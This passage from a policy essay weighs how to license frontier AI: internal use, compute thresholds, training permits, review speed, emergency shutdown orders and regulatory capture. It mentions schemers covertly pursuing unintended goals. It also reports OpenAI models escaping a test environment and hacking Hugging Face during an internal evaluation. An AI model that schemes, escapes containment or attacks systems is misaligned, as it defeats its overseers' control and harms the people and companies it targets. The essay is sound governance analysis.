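In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect AI companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and sometimes only internally. A system in internal use may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the public version, and staff and other AI systems have privileged access to it. The company can also give it the most valuable work, above all AI research. Competition may then lead companies to release less, since a firm can use its best model privately to get further ahead without showing rivals what the model can do.

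They concentrate on two dangers. First, a company might unknowingly delegate its research to a scheming system, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such a system could gain resources while appearing to do its job. Second, very fast internal progress could give the company enough power to disrupt democratic government before outsiders realised what was happening.

These are scenarios, but the use that most worries Stix and colleagues has become much less hypothetical since they wrote. METR has found that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic.

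Internal use also makes harm harder to correct. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (January 2026) points out that when a public product goes wrong, people notice and the company often fixes it, whereas internal use produces no such signals. The paper also finds that most legal duties begin only at external release. In the earlier formula, a shift towards internal use therefore lowers both *c*, the share of harm that society would correct by itself, and *g*, the share that depends on a release licence. This makes a check inside the company more valuable and a check at release less valuable.

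Legislatures may not need a new legal concept to license internal use. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 American and European laws and proposals and found that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. Some definitions explicitly include internal use. Relying on a broad reading of the others would be unwise, because a company could contest it in court. The Senate's 2025 bill rules out such a reading by counting only access from outside the company. The SAFE AI Act avoids the problem by requiring tests before internal use. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would also let CAISI require a set level of meaningful human oversight, which would in effect allow officials to ban fully automated AI research.

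Internal use has a less obvious starting point. A company has to run a model to test it, and may try many versions before choosing one. If each version needed a licence, the authority would spend most of its time on models the company was about to discard. A workable law would probably let developers run tests in an isolated environment, and require permission when a new generation of model first gets access to the company's own code or training systems. Minor updates could require only a notice.

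Stix and colleagues recommend that companies adopt some of this themselves. They want companies to test for scheming before using a system internally, and to limit which employees can use it and for what. An internal board would supervise these decisions, while a separate team would monitor how staff used the system. Selected officials would receive a document describing the system's abilities and safeguards before internal use began. In return, governments might offer help with energy supplies and security. This is closer to notification than to licensing, but it would be an important improvement on the present arrangement because officials would at least know that the model existed. They would still need some power to stop its use if the document alarmed them.

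### Measuring a training run

A licence for training needs a trigger that officials can apply before there is a model to test. Most proposals use training compute, the total number of computing operations used to train the model.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, explain the arithmetic with Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 a week. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the 2025 Senate bill, would therefore take 20,000 of these chips about six months at full speed, and longer in practice because chips spend some time waiting for data.

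A developer can also estimate the number of training operations from its plans. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of weights by the number of training tokens, and then by six. A model with a trillion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold.

The amount of computation used in training is a convenient trigger for licensing. Developers have to plan their computing budgets anyway, and the firm that supplies the chips can check the total without seeing the model's design. With a given training method, a developer can't reduce the computation without getting a weaker model. High thresholds also spare most small firms. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the computing for a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million.

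Computation is much more loosely connected to danger. More computation usually reduces a model's prediction errors, which usually makes the model more capable, and more capable models are usually riskier, but there are exceptions at every stage. A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate over time, because better algorithms let developers build dangerous models while staying below it, and cheaper chips let more small firms afford to cross it. Heim and Koessler cite a doubling every 2.1 years in the computation a dollar buys, which would reduce that $70 million to about $17.5 million by 2028.

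They therefore recommend using compute only as an initial filter, to identify models that deserve closer scrutiny. They add that cruder measures should trigger requirements that are less burdensome and easier to reverse. By that reasoning, a developer that crosses a compute threshold should have to notify officials and secure its weights, but crossing the threshold is a poor reason to forbid the training run.

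Reasoning at run time makes the filter leakier still. Many models now work through a problem at length before answering, and the extra computation, called inference compute, can make up for a smaller training run. Ord's rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in inference is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training:

*effective training compute = training compute × (inference multiplier)^0.7*

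Suppose a company trains a model with 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the Senate bill's threshold, and then uses 10,000 times the usual computation on each answer. The extra computation has the same effect as multiplying the training computation by about 630, so the model performs like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 operations. A model trained with 10^25 operations would need about 27 times the usual computation per answer to match one trained at the threshold.

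Ord notes, however, that many techniques stop helping after a while, and using 10,000 times the computation for each answer is expensive. The gains are largest on long, methodical tasks and on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. This is unlikely to reassure a regulator much, since finding and exploiting a software flaw is often a long, methodical task whose result a computer can check.

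Legislators can't easily fix the threshold by adding inference to the total, because the total would then depend on how each customer used the model, and a company could not know it before release. Ord considers a second, lower threshold for models trained to benefit from long reasoning, though this would make the rule more complicated, with fewer clear lines. *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveys ways of governing AI at run time, describes an emerging view that compute thresholds remain useful for pre-screening but aren't enough to regulate AI on their own.

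Companies can also use inference during training. A developer runs a model for a long time on each problem, trains a new version to reach the same answers quickly, and repeats the process with the new version. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. It used its current network to search many moves ahead, trained the network to predict what the search would find, and searched again with the better network. After 36 hours it played better than the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol after months of training.

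Ord was unsure whether the same cycle would work for general-purpose models. If it does, a company could greatly improve its best model without outsiders knowing. On Ord's reading, the EU's AI Act would count the computation towards its threshold but require oversight only once the company deployed the model in the EU. A training licence would have to specify whether each cycle was a new training run.

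### Permission to train

The most ambitious American proposal for controlling development is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would ban some systems permanently and require permission for others. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. A system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity would also count.

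For advanced systems short of that, the bill would halt development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written rules and set up a review process. Companies would then need permits to work on advanced AI, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). The department's secretary would decide what counts as advanced and could change the threshold as the technology changed. Companies would have to give the secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years, and employees could be barred from the industry for ten. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), an Associated Press report, adds that advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment,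 so the bill appears to control both development and release.

The movable threshold is better than a number fixed in statute, and access to data centres would let officials check what a company was training. The definitions are the main problem. An article in the libertarian magazine Reason, *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), argues that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The wording supports this, because current models match people on many kinds of mental work and the summary doesn't define "broad range". If a court read the definition widely, companies would have few advanced models left to seek permits for.

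Even with better drafting, officials would have to decide whether to approve a training run before anyone had seen what the model could do, and the company's forecast would also be part of its case for approval. If officials had to predict whether Heron would help novices with pathogens, they might approve almost everything or almost nothing.

Anderljung and colleagues sensibly reply that officials can judge other things first. A development licence could require enough security to protect the weights from theft, a register of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before training starts. An inspector can check all of these while the model is still being planned.

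They point to two American precedents. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before test flights and must fly under special restrictions. Most people who possess, use or transfer certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the government, follow handling rules, pass a security assessment and accept inspections. Neither permission depends on knowing how the research will turn out. The comparison with pathogens is imperfect because officials have a list of the dangerous ones but no such list of training runs. They would therefore have to impose the same precautions on every large run to protect against the few that produce something dangerous.

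Officials could also grant permission in stages. Developers save copies of a model partway through training, and Anderljung and colleagues suggest that requiring tests on these copies may be sensible. Officials could approve the start of a run based on its security, provided the developer pauses if a partly trained model passes an agreed level of ability. They would then rely on a series of measurements instead of a forecast about the whole run, though the model may still change a good deal between the last measurement and the end of training.

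Anderljung and colleagues also list avoiding large jumps in capability between model generations as a possible safety standard. A regulator might enforce it by capping the increase in computation from one model to the next. That would make jumps less likely but could not prevent them, since better algorithms can also cause them.

The licences would protect against different events in Heron's case:

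| How the harm happens | Release licence | Internal-use licence | Training licence with security conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy the weights in February | No protection | Helps if the theft comes after officials have checked security | Security is in place before the weights exist |
| Heron does damage while working for its developer | No protection | Officials can refuse or limit the use | Helps only if the conditions cover internal use |
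| A customer misuses Heron in March | Officials can refuse release | Officials may learn of the danger but need another power to stop the sale | Little protection unless tests during training reveal the danger |
| A foreign company publishes a similar model | No protection | No protection | No protection |

An earlier licence works best as an addition to a release licence. The best combination is probably light conditions on training, a stricter check before a new generation does important work inside the company, and a decision on release. The check before internal use deserves priority because the model can be tested by then and has usually had little chance to do harm.

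### Models beyond the licence

None of these licences would cover a foreign developer that publishes its model's weights. An American law could stop companies from selling or hosting the model in the United States, but people could still download it elsewhere and share copies.

The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model on 3 December, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI looked only at cybersecurity and found a gap of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that other developers commonly reproduced or improved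 on new results within one to two years. These figures measure different things, but they suggest that a national licence now gains less time than it would have in 2023.

How much protection that time provides depends mostly on how long defenders need to prepare. Suppose officials refuse to let Heron's maker release it, defenders start preparing at once, and an equally dangerous open-weight model appears three months later. The refusal removes three quarters of the time defenders would have been exposed if they need four months to prepare, but only an eighth if they need two years. If the open-weight model appeared after six months instead, the refusal would remove all of the exposure in the first case and a quarter in the second.

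A licence is therefore more useful against attacks that a software update can stop than against a weakness in encryption, which organisations may need years to replace. In both cases officials would have to tell defenders about the danger, because refusing a licence but keeping the reasons secret would waste the three months.

The interval could be longer than the estimates suggest. Some open-weight developers may train on the answers of closed models, in which case keeping Heron off the market would slow them down too. If an open-weight model needs a great deal of computation for each answer, as Ord expects for some, fewer attackers will be able to afford its full abilities. Anderljung and colleagues also note that people usually run frontier models on advanced hardware rented from cloud companies, and an American authority could regulate the American ones.

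The delay before anyone can download an equivalent of a closed model could also be much shorter than three months. If someone steals Heron's weights and posts them online, there is no delay, so the security conditions in a training licence also protect the time that a release licence provides. A law that covered only American developers would not apply to a foreign company that reached a dangerous ability first. Sanders and Casar's summary includes export controls and international agreements as well as domestic rules, and an agreement with China would do more to address this problem than a stricter American licence. Without one, officials can gain time mainly by learning about models sooner. Raschka's three months start when a closed model goes on public sale. If Heron's maker used it internally for four months first and had to notify officials at the start, officials would have about seven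 months to warn defenders before anyone could download an equivalent.

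## How quickly a regulator can act

A few months' notice is useful only to officials who can act within a few months. A dangerous model may exist before Congress has passed a law and an agency has written the rules under it. Officials may also take too long to review a model, or approve it and then be slow to withdraw permission when new evidence appears.

The harm from a delay depends on which step is slow. Until there is a law, nothing stops a developer from releasing a model. Under a full licence, a slow review mostly harms the developer and its customers, but under a licence with a deadline, it allows the developer to release the model unexamined. A slow withdrawal leaves people using a model that officials already have reason to think is dangerous.

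### Growth during a delay

If some measure of AI progress doubles at a steady rate, then during a delay it grows by a factor of

*2^(delay ÷ doubling time)*

During a three-month review, capability would grow by about 19% if it doubles every year, and would double if it doubles every three months.

The three-month figure comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which measured how efficiently AI models choose experiments. The model being tested proposes an experiment, a separate AI agent codes and runs it, and the model decides what to try next. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data, with a budget of 40 hours on one advanced chip for each attempt. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the models were compared with the best human attempt. A model that needs 20 hours to reach a score that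 took the expert 40 has an efficiency of 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had an efficiency of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Until December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models doubled about every 14 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months (confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0). Jaffe and Sherburn also recorded the quality of the models' final results, regardless of computing time, and found that these scores doubled only every 14.6 months.

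| Delay | Growth in efficiency | Range for efficiency | Growth in final scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.26 times | 1.15 to 1.5 | 1.05 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 1.5 to 3.4 | 1.15 times |
| 10 months | About 10 times | 4 to 59 | 1.6 times |
| 18 months | 64 times | 12 to about 1,500 | 2.4 times |

If both trends continued for 18 months, models would become 64 times better or 2.4 times better at the same tasks, depending on which result someone quoted. This is the main reason not to treat the three-month doubling as growth in general capability. Efficiency measures how soon a model reaches a given result, and a model that reaches it 64 times sooner won't necessarily reach a better one.

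The tasks were also tidier than most frontier research, since they ran on a single chip and had quick, reliable scoring. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by half or more, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. They classified 540 of the models' submissions and found none that contained an essential component new to the research literature. Because all the tasks concern AI research, the trend can't show when a model like Heron will become dangerous.

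The trend covers less than a year of models, so projecting it over 18 months goes well beyond the data. It might also underestimate future growth, since companies may not yet be training models directly for this skill. It works best as a fairly pessimistic assumption for comparing delays, and it shows how quickly a sensible deadline can go out of date. During a ten-month review, efficiency would have grown by a factor of 1.6 at the earlier rate, but would grow by a factor of 10 at the current rate.

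### Passing a law and writing the rules

Congress can draft AI bills quickly, but passing them has been much harder. According to the online essay *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, seven weeks passed between the discussion draft of the FRONTIER Act in June 2026 and its introduction in July, which is fast for Congress on any subject. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have created an AI safety review office and an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI safety. The FRONTIER Act proposed a very similar post in 2026, and it still doesn't exist. Stan reported that Senator Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

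A new law also needs implementing rules, and the July version of FRONTIER allowed 180 days for three sets of them, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). They would cover the minimum contents of developers' safety frameworks, the licensing of independent verifiers, and what counts as a substantial modification. If efficiency doubled every three months, it would grow fourfold in that time. The deadline also looks optimistic, given that officials had still not settled a key term for a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks four years later, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

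Hashim and colleagues think the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem is the 18-month wait for most of its measures. Congress could shorten the wait by putting a few simple duties in the statute and leaving the agency to refine them. The Secure AI Act, a bill from Senator Mark Warner, comes close to this. According to the law firm King & Spalding's briefing *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model at least 21 days before release, but would not need its approval. A duty to give access needs far fewer rules than a duty to meet a safety standard, but it also achieves less, because this bill, like the Senate's 2025 bill, gives officials no power to block a release.

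### Reviewing one model

The June 2026 order allows up to 30 days for government access. Lewis Brisbois' *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the administration had earlier considered 90 days. The table compares these periods with others, using the three-month doubling time.

| Review | Length | Growth in efficiency meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
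| Secure AI Act (proposed) | At least 21 days | 1.17 times |
| June 2026 order | Up to 30 days | 1.26 times |
| Senate bill for an AI Safety Board | 45 days | 1.4 times |
| Period first considered for the June order | 90 days | 2 times |
| FDA goal, priority review | 6 months | 4 times |
| FDA goal, standard review | 10 months | About 10 times |
| Safety review for a reactor in Wyoming | About 18 months | 64 times |

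The periods for AI are even shorter than they look, because evaluators usually have to produce much of the evidence themselves after they get access. The FDA, by contrast, spends its months checking evidence that a company took years to collect. Thirty days is enough to run existing tests on Heron, but probably not to build a new test for an unexpected ability or to study how a model changes the company that made it. METR's staff needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to establish that the company's progress had roughly doubled.

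The FDA's experience suggests that more funding can shorten reviews considerably. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies for reviewing their applications, and in return the agency agreed to meet deadlines. It used the fees to hire many more reviewers. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. The FDA now aims to decide 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority applications (those for drugs that could significantly improve treatment) within six. For drugs with a new active ingredient, those periods start after a 60-day initial check.

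Deadlines may also lead officials to hurry. Daniel Carpenter, co-author of *An FDA for AI?*, reported with two colleagues in 2008 that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline went on to have more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. The worry is reasonable for AI too, because an official who has found nothing wrong as the deadline nears has a strong incentive to approve the model, even if the tests were poor.

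A thorough safety review of a nuclear reactor can take about 18 months. In May 2024, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted TerraPower's application to build a reactor in Wyoming. It finished its safety evaluation in December 2025, ahead of schedule. The evaluation covered only construction, and TerraPower needs a separate licence to operate the plant. Unlike a reactor, a frontier model may no longer be worth selling after such a long wait, so a review on this timetable would effectively ban most models.

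### Staff and money

Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, a think tank's case for mandatory review, puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, which it considers too small for the centre to assess models systematically. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an online essay, notes that two senior people, Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, recently left CAISI, and doesn't expect the centre to work particularly well in the near future.

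The essay's main criticism is that Congress might make this worse. The June draft authorised $100 million a year for three years and let officials pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. The July version gave most of the work to a new Under Secretary, who would have had no authorised budget, no special hiring powers and very limited power to charge fees. Filling the post, setting up an office and writing the rules would all have had to happen within the same 180 days. The bill had only just been introduced, so its drafters could still have fixed this, but good evaluators are scarce and AI companies pay them very well.

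A staff shortage does more damage under some laws than others. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal regulation would let a developer release its model if CAISI missed its deadline, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Cutting the evaluators' budget under such a rule has much the same effect as weakening the safety standard. If the law required a full licence, the same cut would keep harmless models off the market for longer.

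Suppose an office can run four reviews at once and each takes a month, so it completes 48 a year. If companies submit 40 models a year, few of them wait long. If they submit 72, the backlog after six months is 12 models, and a new applicant waits three months for its review to start. With a strict deadline instead of a queue, a third of the models would go on sale without a review. This is why fast continuous gains are hard on a regulator, even if no single model is especially surprising. With a single jump, officials can postpone their routine work and assign everyone to one model.

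Evaluators could also use AI to work faster, and do so cheaply. In Jaffe and Sherburn's experiments, an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while an attempt by a human expert cost $9,123. But the models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. An official needs this skill to decide whether Heron's score is a real warning or an accident. AI could take over much of the routine testing, but for now people would still have to make the final judgement, which would limit how quickly a regulator could act.

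### Withdrawing permission

Withdrawing a model requires someone to notice the danger, officials to decide what to do, and the company to switch the model off. In June 2026, all of this took three days from the launch of Fable 5, partly because officials did not explain their decision. Six days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked the Commerce Department for information on its legal authority, technical evaluations and review process, according to the Office of Congressman Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026).

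Noticing the danger will often take longest. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the FRONTIER Act cut the time for reporting an incident from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours. This is a clear improvement, but a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. If Heron became more dangerous in April because of a customer's laboratory software, its developer might not find out for months.

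### Emergency orders

Several bills would give officials an explicit power to stop a model at short notice. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced one on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the most powerful models would need a shutdown mechanism, and a company without one could pay up to $2 million a day. In certain emergencies, including a loss of control, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit its model. A company that ignored the order could pay up to $20 million a day.

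An emergency order removes most of the delay in deciding, and requiring the switch to be built beforehand removes most of the delay in carrying out the decision, but neither helps anyone notice the problem. Hugging Face announced the attack before the public knew whose models were responsible, and officials would not have known which company to send an order to until they learned this. The bill also leaves the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to decide which companies, models and incidents are covered, so officials might be unable to use the emergency power until ordinary rule-making is complete. Shutting down a developer's servers also does not affect copies of the weights elsewhere.

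Legislators could help a regulator act quickly by combining its power to order a halt with prompt incident reports and by putting the power's basic scope in the statute. The SAFE AI Act does some of this, since its halting orders would be available almost immediately, while most of the bill would take effect later. The July version of FRONTIER would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend training and internal use as well as release, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. Covering training and internal use matters because the OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and one of them had not been released.

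The standard of proof matters as much as the speed. According to Hashim, Anthropic's draft bill would arguably make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is today. A power that officials can use only after long preparation for court is of little use in an emergency. But the events of June showed the opposite risk. A reasonable compromise would let an order take effect at once and lapse after a few weeks unless officials published their reasons and defended them.

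### Limits on growth

Officials could also try to slow capability growth. The SAFE AI Act draft would let CAISI require companies to set and keep limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. Such limits would lengthen the doubling time in the delay formula, which would give every other part of the system more time. If the doubling time rose from three months to six, capabilities would grow by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2 during a three-month review, and by a factor of 8 instead of 64 over 18 months.

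Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*How to pace the US frontier*, 2026) use "pacing" to mean moderating when AIs above a given capability level are developed in a given place. They wrote after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development.

Measurement is the hardest part. The same experiment gave doubling times of 3 and 14.6 months, depending on the measure, so a company could comply with a limit on final scores while breaking a limit on efficiency. A company also can't know exactly how capable a model is until it has trained it, and by then it may have exceeded the limit. Limits on computing power are easier to check in advance but, like compute thresholds, they miss gains from better algorithms. A limit therefore works best against fast continuous gains,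 where past measurements predict the next model's capabilities fairly well. It can't rule out a jump, but it could require the company to stop and report one.

Better data would help regulators. According to Congressman Whitesides's office, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems research and develop their successors on their own. A legislature could sensibly pass this bill first, because officials need to know the normal rate of growth before they can limit it.

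Many people object that limits at home would let China win. Lifland and colleagues reply that the limits would slow China down too, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms and weights to steal. This is probably right while Chinese companies depend on American progress, but the argument would weaken as they closed the remaining gap of a few months.

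### Staged and expiring licences

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a few users first and adds more as evidence accumulates. Anthropic did this by choice with Mythos, and OpenAI did it at the government's request with GPT-5.6. A staged release lets people learn from real use, which testing alone can't do, while few are exposed. It also gives defenders a chance to fix the weaknesses the model finds.

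However, the early stages are a poor test for rare failures. If one request in a million produces instructions for a weapon, 1,000 partners making 100 requests each would together have only about a 10% chance of seeing it happen. Trusted partners are also unlikely to behave like attackers, though officials could ask some of them to try. Officials could use the early stages mainly to prepare defences. When gains are fast, the stages need to be short, because three one-month stages give efficiency time to double before the public gets the model.

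To renew an expiring licence, the developer must show that the model is still safe with the tools and techniques that have appeared since it was approved. If officials approved Heron in February for three months, they would test it again in May, a month after the laboratory software had made it dangerous. Under a permanent licence, Heron would stay on sale until somebody noticed the danger.

Officials can use the delay formula to estimate roughly how long a licence should last. They decide how much growth they can tolerate between tests, then calculate how long that growth takes. If they accept 1.5-fold growth, a licence should last about seven and a half weeks when the doubling time is 3 months, and about eight and a half months when the doubling time is 14.6 months. Under gradual gains, annual renewal might be enough.

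With 30 models on sale, three-month licences would require 120 renewals a year, but the hypothetical office could handle only 48. Each missed renewal would also shut off a model that hospitals and businesses might depend on. Officials could reduce the work by retesting only what has changed, or by extending licences automatically unless new evidence appears, but automatic extension would leave the regulator with little more than the power to recall a model.

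### Licensing the developer

A developer-wide licence avoids the queue of models because officials would examine each company, perhaps once a year, instead of each model. There are far fewer frontier developers than models, and the work would hardly grow if every company released models twice as often. This is a strong practical argument for Ball and Ramakrishnan's company-based approach. The licence's conditions could also cover internal use from the start, without anyone having to decide when a model counts as deployed.

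When capabilities improve gradually, a company's record with its last model is good evidence about the next, so the risk that a new model surprises a well-run company is tolerable. After a jump in capabilities, that record is much less relevant.

Legislators could add a licence condition requiring the company to pause and notify officials whenever a model scores well above the trend. Officials would then review only those models, though they would depend on the company to measure the trend honestly. They would also need a milder penalty than suspending or cancelling the licence. Suspension could take all of a developer's models off the market at once, and officials may be so reluctant to do this that the company stops worrying about it.

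### Private verifiers

Another way to add capacity is to have private organisations do the checking. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find better methods. Governments would supervise the regulators and could withdraw their licences.

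Private verifiers could pay higher salaries than a government agency and expand more quickly when the number of models grew. They could also try different tests, which is useful when nobody knows which tests are best. But they would recruit from the same small group of experts, and somebody would have to license them first, which under the July version of FRONTIER required one of the three sets of rules. They also wouldn't necessarily speed up decisions on individual models. In the earlier draft, according to the Institute for Law & AI, independent companies would regularly evaluate whether a developer was doing enough to reduce risks.

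Checking the verifiers is harder for catastrophic risks than for ordinary ones. If a private regulator approved cars, the government could compare accident rates and soon find out which one was too lenient. A verifier that is careless about pathogens may have a perfect record until the first disaster. Government evaluators could answer part of this objection by retesting a random tenth of the models and withdrawing the licence of any verifier that had missed something serious. (Developers would normally pay the verifiers, which creates a separate problem.)

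The table gives a rough judgement of how each device would do in the four cases.

| Device | Gradual gains | Fast continuous gains | Jump visible before release | Jump during internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency orders | Rarely needed | Useful against individual models | Can hold the model if officials know about it | Can stop the use if somebody reports it |
| Growth limits | Probably not worth the cost | Most useful here | Company may discover the breach only after training | May slow the research that leads to the jump |
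| Staged release | Finds common faults cheaply | Useful if the stages are short | Limits early exposure | No help |
| Expiring licences | Annual renewal may be enough | Keep approvals current, with a heavy workload | Add little to the first review | Help only if the licence covers internal use |
| Developer-wide licences | Probably enough for most harms | Avoid the queue | May miss the surprising model | Help if the conditions cover internal use |
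| Private verifiers | Time to learn which ones are good | Add capacity | Depend on the verifier's skill | Help only with permanent access |

Emergency orders and a simple duty to give officials access need the fewest new rules, so Congress could bring them into force within weeks of passing a law. Growth limits, expiring licences and private verifiers would take longer, and an agency with CAISI's present budget could not run all three. If a model's capabilities jump during internal use, every measure in the table depends on somebody inside the company noticing it and telling officials. Permanent evaluators or protected whistleblowers might therefore save more time than a shorter review period.

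## Regulatory capture and the protection of established firms

Evaluators who work inside an AI company for years will depend on its staff for information, and some will hope for a job there. This could make them reluctant to refuse a licence, even if their work saves the regulator time. Critics call this regulatory capture, but they often use the term for two other problems that have different causes and need different remedies.

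Suppose Heron's maker is a start-up and a much larger company has a similar model. An honest authority requires testing, security work and legal advice that cost each company $10 million. The large company can easily afford this, but the start-up gives up. This is incumbent entrenchment, which can happen without anyone behaving badly.

Now suppose the authority relies on the companies for information and for its staff's future jobs, and it approves both models without asking about pathogens. The industry has captured the regulator, which is lax towards every company. This benefits the start-up but harms the public.

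The authority might also approve the large company's model in a week and ignore Heron's application because the start-up's founder has criticised the president. Such favouritism requires officials with wide discretion, and companies are often its victims. The economist Fred McChesney argued in 1987 that politicians can profit just by threatening an industry, since firms will pay to avoid a harmful rule as well as to get a helpful one.

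An argument against licensing needs to specify whether it objects to lax approval or to the exclusion of start-ups. An authority that approves every application at low cost to the applicant is lax but won't keep many start-ups out, whereas demanding safety tests can exclude them without the authority being lax. A licence that combined expensive paperwork with easy tests could cause both problems, which would be worse than either alone.

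### Stigler's theory and a stricter test

The idea that companies might want regulation comes largely from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A government can do things for firms that they can't do for themselves, such as forbidding new competitors. Firms also have more reason to lobby than their customers do. If a rule moves $1 billion a year from 200 million customers to five firms, each customer loses $5 and each firm gains $200 million. One of Stigler's examples was the federal board that licensed American airlines and had not allowed a new major carrier since 1938.

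The theory of regulatory capture applies to frontier AI because the industry has few firms and very large stakes. But the theory can make almost any rule look suspicious, because even a good safety rule may benefit the firms that find it easiest to follow.

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter, who also co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, and David Moss called for better evidence of capture. They define capture as regulation that consistently or repeatedly serves the industry instead of the public "by the intent and action of the industry itself" (quoted in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, New Rambler Review). To prove capture, one must therefore show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry's efforts caused the move.

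The public interest is the hardest of these to establish. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests looking at the purposes that Congress wrote into law. This doesn't help much with AI licensing yet, because Congress hasn't passed a licensing law. Carpenter also treats capture as a matter of degree. A weakly captured regulator may still do more good than no regulator, so evidence of some capture doesn't automatically justify abolition. Moss and Carpenter conclude that there is no longer compelling evidence for the older view that powerful firms always buy barriers to entry.

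### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it, but it lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Congress has long allowed this, partly because the agency has too few engineers. The FAA used to appoint these employees itself, but rules from 2005 let Boeing choose and manage them.

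The 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down based on data from a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful during development, and some of the FAA staff who most needed to know about the change were unaware of it. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided how much training crews would need.

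The House transportation committee's investigators reported in 2020 that they had found problems beyond deception. FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own technical experts on other safety questions. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees who did the FAA's work said they had perceived potential undue pressure. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that, if left unfixed, the aircraft might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but the agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

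This is a fairly strong case of capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. The industry had pushed for more delegation, and Congress expanded it only weeks before the first crash. Managers who overruled their experts in Boeing's favour were moving policy towards the industry. The evidence that delegation as a whole went against the public interest is weaker, since no passenger died in an accident on an American airline between early 2009 and early 2018. Part of the failure was also the agency's ignorance, since Boeing would have had less need to deceive an agency it fully controlled.

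An AI licensing authority could be captured in the same way, without bribery, if it started with too few experts, left testing to people paid by developers, and gradually lost the ability to check their work. The FAA's lax oversight of Boeing did not help keep new manufacturers out, so the case supports the worry about capture much more than the one about entrenchment.

### What AI policy experts reported

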